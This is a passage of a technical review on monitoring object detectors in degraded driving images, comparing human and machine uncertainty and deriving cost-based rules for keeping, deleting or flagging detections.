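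A monitor can also predict whether the detector's overall accuracy on an image is low. This accuracy reflects false alarms and badly placed boxes as well as misses. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) calculated average precision for each labelled image and marked the worst images as failures. They then trained a small classifier to predict these failures from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every feature map in the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts features.

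The table shows AUROC for Faster R-CNN with its smaller backbone on two driving datasets. The mean score is the average over all boxes scoring above 0.5.

| Training images | Test images | Mean score | Failure classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 32.0 | 90.2 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 65.3 | 82.0 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 62.3 | 85.6 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 50.7 | 69.6 |

The mean score was above 50% on one dataset and below 50% on the other, so a rule that gave some warning on one would have given the wrong signal on the other. The mean leaves out any object whose score has fallen below 0.5, which is one reason not to trust it. The classifier did much better on images similar to its training images. With a larger backbone, it reached just 58.7% when trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI.

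In that last test, the classifier still warned about 81.4% of the images on which accuracy was too low. But when most images are bad, a monitor can catch most of them by warning nearly all the time. The low AUROC shows that the classifier was hardly better than chance at telling which images were worse.

The choice of features may matter as much as the choice of classifier. *TRIM* reports that the early layers of lidar detectors are more informative for monitoring than the final ones because they keep more spatial detail. Similarly, the degradation monitor's AUROC at severity 1 fell from 88.6% to 81.9% when it used only the last backbone layer.

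Some monitors check for contradictions between detections instead of learning from past failures. One method described in the survey by Rahman and colleagues uses a detection from one camera of a stereo pair to predict where the object should appear in the other camera's image. If there is no matching detection, this suggests that the detector missed the object in the second image. The method can catch a missed pedestrian when a raindrop blocks one camera's view, but fog or darkness is more likely to hide the pedestrian from both cameras, leaving no mismatch to detect.

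### Estimating recall at the operating threshold

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) try to use a single unlabelled image to estimate how many objects a detector is missing, which an operator cannot learn from a warning that conditions have changed. They applied 17 kinds of degradation to labelled photographs, ran an unchanged YOLOv10 person detector on them, and measured recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold. They grouped severities 3 to 5 of each degradation into one condition and treated clean images as another, for a total of 18.

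Next they trained a monitor to predict these curves from the detector's internal features. If an image is blurred, the monitor should output the recall the detector typically reaches on images with that kind of blur, at any threshold the engineer chooses. The prediction applies to such images as a group, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether the detector has missed someone in this particular image.

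The monitor cut the average error of the predicted precision–recall curves to 0.054, from 0.128 for a single average curve. Becker, Weiss and Hübner then used the predictions to choose a threshold for each image, aiming for the highest F1, a combination of precision and recall:

| How the threshold is chosen | F1, averaged over conditions | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.264, the best value on clean images | 0.641 | 0.148 |
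| Fixed at 0.175, the best value for the average curve | 0.654 | 0.285 |
| Predicted from each image | 0.660 | 0.327 |
| Looked up, with the true condition known | 0.660 | 0.344 |

The predicted thresholds performed as well as thresholds chosen with knowledge of the true condition. But about two-thirds of the improvement over the clean-image threshold came from using a lower fixed threshold, which needs no monitor. The rest of the improvement was small, and performance got slightly worse in some conditions, including fog. Across all test images, lower thresholds raised recall from 0.512 to 0.566 and more than doubled the false alarms.

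For warnings, the predicted recall may be more useful than the new threshold. A system could alert the driver whenever its estimated recall fell below, say, 0.4, even if the image had no boxes. The paper doesn't test this use, and its results on controlling false alarms suggest caution. Without calibration, the predictions exceeded the limit of 0.1 false alarms per image in about 10 of the 18 conditions. Calibration on labelled validation images brought all 18 within the limit, but doesn't guarantee the same in conditions the monitor has never encountered. On new combinations of degradations, the monitor made fewer large errors than a method that looked up stored curves, but it was more accurate on only 46% of the combinations.

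### A degraded image is not a failed detection

A monitor of image condition can wrongly warn about a foggy image in which the detector has found everyone, or fail to warn when the detector misses someone in a clear image. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the same argument about tests for unfamiliar inputs in general. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar data did not identify those that caught errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a familiar input doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model usually gets some of its own training images wrong.

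GRAM scored 85.9% at separating severely corrupted images from clean ones in Becker and colleagues' tests, but only 52.5% at recognising missed people in ordinary photographs in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different versions of YOLO, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. YOLOv8 missed more than a third of the people in the ordinary photographs, and GRAM's measure of unusual features gave almost no indication of which ones.

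The distance monitor can also give needless warnings. It separated the mildest synthetic fog from clean images at 98.7% and the mildest contrast loss at 98.8%, but in Belal and colleagues' tests, neither condition reduced YOLO-World's accuracy much. A driver with this monitor could get a warning at the first sign of haze and learn to ignore the warnings.

Becker and colleagues accept that their score does not predict failure in an individual image, but they show that it is related to failure across conditions. For 24 kinds of degradation at five levels each, they compared how easily the monitor recognised the condition with how much accuracy YOLOv10 lost. The rank correlation was 0.85, so conditions that were easier to recognise were generally also more harmful. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, partly because recognition reaches its maximum while accuracy can still fall much further.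 The monitor is therefore better at indicating that the environment is risky than how much the detector is missing.

A perfect predictor of misses would give no advance warning. As fog thickens, it would raise its first alarm in the same frame as the detector's first miss, when the car may already be too close to stop. A monitor of image condition can warn earlier, although warning early causes some of its needless alarms. It is unknown whether the warning would come early enough, because Becker and colleagues did not compare the timing of the first alarm with that of the first missed object, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested only separate photographs.

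Training a predictor of misses requires labelled failures, which may not resemble the failures in a new city or in snow. The distance monitor needs only clean images and software to degrade them, but it can't help with a sharp photograph of a partly hidden pedestrian.

A system can use both. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement for a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. One monitor checks that the aircraft is within its approved operating conditions, a second checks whether four properties of the image lie within their usual ranges, and a third checks the detector's internal features for signs that its output may be wrong. More monitors cover more kinds of failure, but they also raise more false alarms. If each of three monitors wrongly flagged 5% of good images, independently of the others, together they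 would flag about 14%. How many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more miss depends on the consequences of each.

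## How human uncertainty compares with model confidence

An engineer deciding which misses to prevent by accepting more false alarms also needs to know which misses were avoidable. If a driver would have seen at a glance a pedestrian the detector missed, the detector is at fault, so people are a natural standard for what a detector should find and when it should be uncertain. The main experiments comparing people with machines used image classifiers, so their results apply to detectors only indirectly.

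### Measuring uncertainty in people and machines

Experimenters record up to four things about people: how often they are right, how confident they say they are, how much they disagree with one another about the same image, and how long they take to answer. For a network, they use the confidence score or the entropy of the class scores. Response time has no real counterpart in an ordinary detector, which takes about as long to process a blurred image as a sharp one.

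A person and a network can be equally accurate but differ in how uncertain they are. For example, each might label 70 of 100 foggy photographs correctly, but the person might be confident about 60 answers and unsure about 40, while the network gives every answer a confidence score of 0.9.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 58 | 2 | 12 | 28 |
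| Network | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the person's 40 unsure answers would catch 28 of their 30 errors, but the network's scores don't help locate its errors. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.88 for the person and 0.50 for the network. Lowering all the network's scores to 0.7 would make it perfectly calibrated but leave its AUROC at 0.50.

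Disagreement within a group also differs from the uncertainty of each member. Suppose ten people each think a blurred animal has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog. If each may give only one label, all ten say "cat", and the entropy of their votes is zero. A network that assigns the same probabilities has an output entropy of 0.61 nats.

### Early experiments with weakening images

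Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested people and three networks on photographs of 16 kinds of object while lowering the contrast or adding noise. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. This made the comparison fairer, because the networks process each image in a single pass. A mild level of noise hardly affected people but removed more than half of each network's accuracy:

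| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with mild noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

In stronger noise, each network gave most images a single label. AlexNet labeled 92% of them "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labeled 63% "dog". People still spread their answers across the 16 categories. These percentages summarize labels over many images and don't measure the networks' confidence in each one. A network could label every image "bottle" with a score of 0.2, which would be a useful warning, or with a score of 0.99.

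*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and newer networks. People were more robust than the networks to all of them except minor colour changes, though only slightly for low contrast. Networks trained on a particular distortion did better than people on that distortion but often failed on others. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on another kind of noise that looks much the same to people. So a detector that outperforms people in the fog it was trained on may still do much worse than people in sleet.

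### Human vision as a requirement

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of experiment into a requirement that engineers can check automatically. The requirement is that a change to an image shouldn't affect the machine's answers if it doesn't affect people's.

The study used eight image changes that represent different hazards for a camera. About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". For each change, five people labelled each of 1,000 altered photographs and another five labelled each original, which gave 80,000 answers in total. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

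To compare different changes on one scale, Hu and colleagues defined the visual change Δv between an original image and its altered version:

- Δv = 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality. It is 1 for a perfect copy and approaches 0 as the visual information in the original disappears. Hu and colleagues then sorted the altered images by visual change and looked for the point at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. They did this once for accuracy and once for consistency, meaning how often people's answers to the altered image matched their answers to the original. The two limits lead to two requirements:

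- Correctness preservation: up to the accuracy limit, the machine must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals.
- Prediction preservation: up to the consistency limit, the machine must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the image has barely changed.

The second requirement needs no labelled images, because it only compares the machine's answers with each other. For frost, the limits are 0.84 and 0.91. A classifier's accuracy should therefore not fall on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84, and its answers should remain consistent up to 0.91. The limits for all eight changes are:

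| Change | Accuracy limit | Consistency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still pick out cars in very blurred photographs, but under colour jitter their accuracy fell at about half as much visual change. The measure of visual change therefore does not fully capture how hard an image is to recognise, and an engineer needs human data for each kind of change. The limits on how much change people can handle also depend on the photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide, both limits for frost were 0.61. A limit measured on large photographs of cars would be far too high for a distant pedestrian.

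None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was stricter for classifiers than for people. A drop in human performance counted only if it was statistically significant, while a classifier passed only if there was 95% confidence that its performance hadn't dropped at all.

For the classifier ResNet-50, Gaussian noise lowered accuracy from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass the test, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, but the total was 1.45. With the same standard deviation, ResNet-50 could have passed only if noise had raised its accuracy by about one point, to more than 100%. The losses on CIFAR-10 are better evidence of a real gap between people and models. For example, JPEG compression that people tolerated lowered one ordinary classifier's accuracy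 from 99.5% to 93.6%.

The consistency requirement also revealed that, under JPEG compression, one of seven classifiers ranked second for preserving accuracy but last for keeping its answers the same. For noise, blur and frost, the standard corruption benchmark for classifiers stops short of the human limits, so a classifier can do well on it and still fail on images that people recognise easily.

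These requirements cover a model's answers but not its confidence scores. A classifier whose score for "car" falls from 0.99 to 0.51 meets them as long as its answer stays "car". Human limits could still help to interpret the warning margin, because a detector that misses a pedestrian people can still see has failed, whether or not it gave a warning.

Hu and colleagues also cover detection in their definitions, using average precision instead of accuracy, but they left experiments on detectors to future work. Researchers would have to ask people whether there are objects in the image and where each one is, and set separate limits for large and small objects.

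### Uncertainty about different images

People and networks may both become less certain as images get worse, but not necessarily about the same images. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared them on three collections of images that several people had labelled. For each image, they calculated the entropy of the human labels and used six methods to estimate the network's uncertainty. A correlation of 1 between the human and network measures would mean that they rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

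| Images | Labels per image | Highest correlation of the six methods | After training on human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, tiny photographs | about 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N, tiny photographs | about 4 to 6 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H, photographs with added noise | about 4 to 6 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The correlation between human disagreement and the network's uncertainty was weak but statistically significant in two of the collections, so Mendes and colleagues' conclusion that there is no clear correlation is too strong for those two. On the noisy photographs, which are closest to a degraded camera image, the correlation was 0.35, so differences in human disagreement account for about 12% of the variation in the network's uncertainty. With only four to six labels per image, chance also strongly affects the measured disagreement, which lowers the correlation that even an ideal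 method could reach.

The last column shows the effect of training the network on the spread of human labels instead of a single correct one. If eight people in ten said "cat" and two said "dog", the network learned to output 0.8 and 0.2. As expected, this made its uncertainty more like people's, but a higher correlation with human votes doesn't by itself mean the scores predict the network's errors better.

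*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found similar results in a larger comparison. It tested eight classifiers on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of small face photographs labelled by emotion. The correlation between a single classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement among the eight classifiers instead improved the correlation little or not at all. On CIFAR-10H, all eight gave the same label to 78% of the images that people had disagreed on.

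Singh and Pakrashi call it a critical failure case when all the classifiers agree on an image but people do not, because no rule based on confidence would send the image to a human expert. But they count people as disagreeing if even one of about 51 raters dissents. If each rater chose a wrong label by accident 2% of the time, 64% of perfectly clear images would have at least one dissenter, which matches the share they found. Accidents can't explain all of the dissent, since much of it was between similar animals such as cats and dogs. Still, the classifiers' agreement was nearly always justified. Their majority label was wrong for only 8 of the 5,044 images on which they all agreed and people did not.

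The results for faces are more worrying. People disagreed about 1,195 faces on which all eight classifiers agreed, and for 103 of those faces (9%), the classifiers' label differed from the majority human label. Checking whether the classifiers agreed would not have revealed those errors.

### What human confidence ratings add

Disagreement is only an indirect measure of how unsure each person is. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that produced the noisy photographs in ImageNet-16H, and its 145 participants also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used these ratings in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* to test whether people and classifiers do better together. The five classifiers, which had trained briefly on noisy images, were less accurate than people at the lowest noise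 level, but most were more accurate than people at the highest.

Yáñez and colleagues combined answers from people and classifiers with a formula that gives more weight to confident answers. At the highest noise level, adding a person to one or two classifiers always improved accuracy, even though most of the classifiers alone were more accurate than people. A person can help a more accurate machine if the two make different mistakes. The 2017 experiments with increasingly degraded images suggested that they do.

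The confidence ratings contributed little. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and used only the answers, teams of people and classifiers did just as well, and teams made up only of classifiers did slightly better, so the benefit on these images came from having a second opinion. But in a different task, predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, removing confidence made the teams less accurate. A three-level confidence rating for a photograph seen in heavy noise may be too coarse to add much to the answer.

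### Who is better at recognising their own errors

A network's confidence scores can serve as a warning if they are lower when the network is wrong, even if its uncertainty doesn't resemble a person's. Classifiers often seem to do better than people on this measure. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured it as AUROC for 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and found values from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. People typically reach about 0.60 to 0.75 in psychology experiments on various tasks, and sometimes much less.

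Galil and colleagues themselves call the comparison somewhat unfair. The human figures come from different tasks, including judgements about memory, and AUROC depends heavily on the mix of questions. If half the images in a test are obvious and half are nearly impossible, anyone who can tell the two halves apart will get a high AUROC. If an experimenter makes all the images equally hard, as psychologists often do, the same person will have little to base confidence on and will get a lower AUROC. However, Galil and colleagues cite one study that gave people and algorithms the same task, and the algorithms were far better than even the best people at telling their correct answers from wrong ones.

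The ImageNet photographs were also undegraded, so these values provide little evidence about fog or darkness. The classifiers had to give an answer for every image, whereas an AUROC calculated from a detector's boxes leaves out missed objects. To recognise a miss, a person has to know that they have overlooked something.

### Confidence that nothing is there

Psychologists distinguish detection (deciding whether anything is there) from discrimination (deciding what it is). *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli* notes that most research on confidence has studied only discrimination. A person who is highly confident in telling a cat from a dog wouldn't necessarily know if they had missed both.

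People find absence harder to judge than presence. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) reviews experiments in which people say whether a faint pattern appeared on a screen. They answer "no" more slowly than "yes", and with less confidence even when "no" is correct. Often they can't tell whether they missed a pattern or there was none.

According to Mazor, a visible object provides direct evidence of its presence, but an absent object provides no evidence. To conclude that something is absent, people have to rely on the belief that they would have noticed it. In Mazor's example, a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell, smells nothing and sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. The mandarin smells normal, so the shopper can be confident that there are no durians nearby, even though the mandarin provides no evidence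 about whether the shop sells durians.

The same reasoning applies to an empty list of boxes. Suppose that a pedestrian is present at a crossing in 20% of images, and that the detector never raises a false alarm. If it outputs no box, the chance that it has missed a pedestrian is:

P(pedestrian | no box) = 0.2 × (1 − recall) / (0.2 × (1 − recall) + 0.8)

When the detector finds no pedestrian, the probability that one is present is 2.4% with a recall of 0.90 in clear weather and 17% with a recall of 0.18 in fog. The fog figure is almost as high as before the detector ran. The detector's output is identical in both cases, so a system can tell them apart only if it has information about how well the detector works in the current conditions. A monitor of image condition can provide this information because it checks the camera's view without looking for pedestrians.

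People are not always good at this check either. When experimenters degrade an image, for example by adding noise, people are less confident about judging something absent than present, and their confidence is a less reliable guide to whether they are right. When experimenters distract people instead, this difference shrinks or even reverses. Mazor considers it likely that people can notice lapses in their own attention but not a loss of information before it reaches awareness. If so, a distracted driver may know to look again, while a driver looking through thin fog may not realise how much it hides. Those experiments used faint patterns on a screen, and drivers can often see real fog, so they may do better than the laboratory results suggest.

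### MetaCOG and a detector's knowledge of its own errors

Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCOG*, tried to give a detector the kind of self-knowledge that people use when they distrust a mirage. Their program, MetaCOG, works with an existing detector and sees only its output. For each class of object, it learns two numbers:

- the hallucination rate λ, the average number of detections per image that match no real object
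- the miss rate 1 − p, where p is the chance that the detector finds an object that is in view

With labelled images, a detector's miss and false-alarm rates can be calculated by counting. MetaCOG estimates them without labels by assuming that objects stay where they are and that two objects can't occupy the same place. Suppose a camera moves around a room and takes 20 pictures. If the detector reports a chair at the same spot in 14 of them, there is probably a chair there, and the detector missed it six times. If it reports a clock in one picture and nothing at that spot in the other 19, the clock was probably a false alarm.

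MetaCOG must estimate the contents of the room and the detector's error rates together, since each estimate depends on the other. It keeps 100 guesses about both and gives more weight to those that better explain the detections. It then uses its estimate of the error rates from one room as the starting point for the next.

Berke and colleagues tested MetaCOG on 100 computer-generated rooms, half for learning and half for testing. The estimated error rates correlated with the true ones at 0.88, and 20 rooms were enough for most of the learning. The table gives accuracy in the test rooms. The middle column shows a version of MetaCOG with fixed error rates instead of learned ones.

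| Detector | Detector alone | With fixed error rates | With learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

For RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, nearly all the improvement depended on learning the error rates, and Faster R-CNN performed worse with wrong rates than it did alone. For DETR, the fixed rates happened to be close to the true ones, so learning them added almost nothing.

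MetaCOG can recover an object that the detector misses in some views, but it needs many views of a scene and the exact position of the camera in each. It also assumes that nothing moves, which is true of furniture but not of pedestrians. If darkness makes the detector miss a person in every view, MetaCOG has no detections from which to infer that the person is there.

Berke and colleagues suggest that a sudden change in the learned error rates could indicate that conditions have changed. A rising miss rate for pedestrians, for example, would be a direct warning. They did not test this idea, and none of their images had fog, noise or blur. The program would also need to process enough objects in the new conditions to detect the change, which could take too long for a car entering a fog bank.

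### The human observer as a standard

Human performance is most useful as a minimum for accuracy. If people can recognise a pedestrian after 200 milliseconds, the image contains enough information, and the engineer can't attribute a miss to the weather. That is a reason to retrain the detector instead of only adding a warning. People who have to act on a warning may also find it easier to accept when the image looks doubtful to them too.

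Human confidence is a poor upper limit for a detector's confidence. Most of the classifiers were more accurate than people on the photographs with the most noise. A detector trained on similar noise might find people that an operator can't see. Lowering its scores to match the operator's doubt would then discard correct detections and make the scores less well calibrated.

A detector that reproduced human uncertainty exactly would also reproduce its faults. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and the AUROC values of 0.60 to 0.75 suggest that they are often only moderately good at recognising their own mistakes.

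Image classifiers can also be confidently wrong about images that people find clear. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each optimised so that two classifiers would confidently give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each classifier predicted it 49% to 51% of the time.

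The average agreement across the four classifiers in that last result had to be 50%, because the two classifiers chose opposite labels and every human answer agreed with exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four agreed with people more than the others did. Better evidence of a gap comes from 17 other classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures that would cause disagreement, so the gap on ordinary fog or blur could be much smaller.

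A detector's score should therefore reflect its own chance of being right, whatever a person would feel about the same image. Comparing the two is still useful for deciding what to do about a low score:

| | Detector usually right | Detector often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the object | High score | Low score or image-level warning now, and better training later |
| People can't see the object | High score, though a person can't check it by looking | Low score or image-level warning, and another sensor or a slower speed |

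Before deployment, an engineer can show the same degraded images to people and to the detector, and record in a table whether people could see each object and whether the detector was right. In use, this information isn't available, so the system has to decide whether to give an ordinary answer from its scores and monitors alone.

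## Rules for abstaining and what they cost

A system with a doubtful box can keep it, delete it, or pass it on marked as doubtful. The best choice depends on how likely the box is to be real and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An engineer can base a rule on penalties for each kind of error, or limit the share of objects the detector may miss and choose a threshold that meets the limit. Both approaches need labelled images that resemble the ones the detector will face, and these images are hardest to get for bad weather.

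### Boxes, regions and whole images

A system abstains when it withholds an ordinary answer and reports that it has done so. For a single box, it can output "possible pedestrian" instead of "pedestrian". For a region, it can mark the left third of the view as unreadable because of mud on the lens, whether or not that area contains any boxes. For a whole image, it can report that visibility is too poor for detection. Rejecting a whole image also discards good boxes on nearby cars, but it can account for a pedestrian the detector missed. Abstaining on individual boxes cannot do this, because a missed pedestrian has no box.

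In Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, a classifier that abstains outputs "don't know". A detector that deletes an uncertain box is not abstaining, because it only outputs a shorter list, and a planner receives the same output as it would for empty road. If the box was on a real pedestrian, the deletion is a miss. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues accordingly count every correct box that their threshold removes as a missed object.

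*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, describes a better approach. When its system abstains, it can keep the prediction as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to handle. A detector could likewise send its doubtful boxes to the planner or operator in a separate list.

### When to keep a box

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost L, so that L is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, the expected costs are:

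- keep the box: 1 − p, because it may be a false alarm
- delete the box: p × L, because it may be a real object

Keeping is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ p × L, which rearranges to:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + L)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the cut-off is 0.1, and if it is as bad as 99, the cut-off is 0.01. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies this rule to a detector for road scenes.

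They also calculate the value of L implied by common ways of choosing a threshold. On their driving images, maximising F1, a standard combination of precision and recall, is equivalent to setting L at about 1.8, so an engineer who picks the threshold with the best F1 is treating a missed pedestrian as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Maximising F2, which gives more weight to recall, is equivalent to setting L at about 6.2.

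### Flagging as a third action

Now suppose the system can also flag a box as doubtful, at a cost of c for the extra check or the brief slowdown. Flagging is the cheapest action when c is below both 1 − p and p × L, which means:

c / L < p < 1 − c

With L = 9 and c = 0.2, the system should keep boxes with probabilities above 0.8, delete those below 0.022, and flag those in between.

| Probability that the box is real | Cost of keeping | Cost of deleting | Cost of flagging | Best action |
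|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.20 | delete |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 | flag |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.70 | 0.20 | flag |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.40 | 0.20 | flag |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.20 | keep |

The upper limit comes from the classic rule for classifiers that can abstain, which *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning applied to the answer "nothing there", where the penalty for a mistake is 9 instead of 1.

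In the foggy street image from the first section, the boxes on pedestrians A, B, C and D scored 0.70, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.08, the post box scored 0.40, and pedestrian E had no box. If these scores are accurate probabilities, the three rules have the following costs:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep boxes scoring at least 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Keep boxes scoring at least 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
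| Flag boxes scoring 0.022 to 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Nine of the ten points in the last row come from pedestrian E, whom no rule about boxes can help.

The uncertain range from 0.3 to 0.7 used in earlier sections is optimal if L = 1 and c = 0.3, which means a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If misses are worse, the lower end should move down. This flags many more boxes, because detectors output far more low-scoring boxes than high-scoring ones. In Taylor and colleagues' training data, YOLOv8x output about 153 boxes per image with scores above 0.001.

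An operator who receives dozens of flags per image will start to ignore them or switch the system off. The calculation above assumes that every flag leads to the right decision. If the operator ignores half of them, and an ignored flag on a real object counts as a miss, flagging has an expected cost of 0.2 + 4.5p. Flagging is then the best action only when p is between 0.044 and 0.145. Above that range, the system should report the box as an ordinary detection, even though most boxes just above 0.145 are false. The cost of a flag therefore depends on how many flags the operator receives, so an engineer has to estimate that number before setting c.

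### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if p is well calibrated. Taylor and colleagues estimate p with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model uses the box's score, size and position, its overlap with other boxes, and some of the detector's internal outputs. On a held-out part of BDD100K, which also supplied the training images, the average gap between estimated and actual probabilities was 0.11 percentage points.

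The estimates were much less accurate on the foggy images of DAWN, a separate collection of road photographs taken in bad weather. With L = 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1%, but in fog 17% of the boxes near it were real. Deleting such a box gives an average loss of 0.17 × 10 = 1.7, while keeping it gives 0.83, so deleting boxes just below the cut-off leads to about twice the loss of keeping them.

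Errors in low probability estimates can be especially harmful. With L = 9 and c = 0.2, deleting a box with an estimated probability of 0.02 and a true probability of 0.10 gives an expected loss of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for flagging it. Keeping a box with an estimated probability of 0.82 and a true probability of 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.5, even though the estimate is further off. Many calibration studies leave out boxes scoring below 0.3, so they don't measure errors in the range where this rule decides what to delete.

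### Errors against the share of cases answered

Costs are often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of deciding what it should cost an autopilot to disengage. They use two quantities that need no costs:

- coverage = cases answered / all cases
- selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose a detector misses someone in 20 of 100 images. If it gives an answer for every image, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 20%. Rejecting the 20 least confident images might remove 12 of the failures, leaving 8 in 80 images, or 10%. Rejecting the 50 least confident might leave 3 failures in the other 50, or 6%. Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to failure, the curve would stay at about 20%.

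Geifman and El-Yaniv's method chooses a cut-off that keeps the selective risk below a target with high probability. It sorts labelled images by confidence and searches for the lowest suitable cut-off. At each step it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors observed so far. They tested it on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. The guarantees below hold with 99.9% probability.

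| Target error | Images answered | Error on answered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

Most of the rejections are needed to remove the last few errors. Lowering the error rate from 6.5% to 4.9% meant rejecting 4% of the images, while lowering it from 1.5% to 0.9% meant rejecting another 6%.

The curve depends only on how the confidence scores rank the cases, so better calibration does not necessarily improve it. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling made a classifier's scores much better calibrated but did not bring its curve closer to that of a perfect ranking. The gap between the two curves also widened as synthetic corruption became more severe. A rule that rejects the least confident images is therefore likely to work worst when it is most needed. The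 paper recommends combining such a rule with a check for changed conditions, such as the image-condition monitors described earlier.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs* examines systems that answer questions about videos. Raising a confidence threshold can smoothly reduce errors as the system answers fewer questions, but can still fail to make it abstain when the video lacks the necessary evidence.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. An engineer can fix the risk and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and minimise the risk. Fixing the coverage limits how often the system refers a case to an operator. But both methods fit the cut-off to past images, so a week of fog can push the risk and the coverage far from their targets.

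For detectors, the curve also depends on whether each case is a box or an image. If the cases are boxes, the curve leaves out missed objects, as calibration error does, and a detector can reach zero risk by keeping only its easiest box. Treating each image as a case avoids this, as long as an image with a missed object counts as a failure.

### Budgets for lost and false boxes

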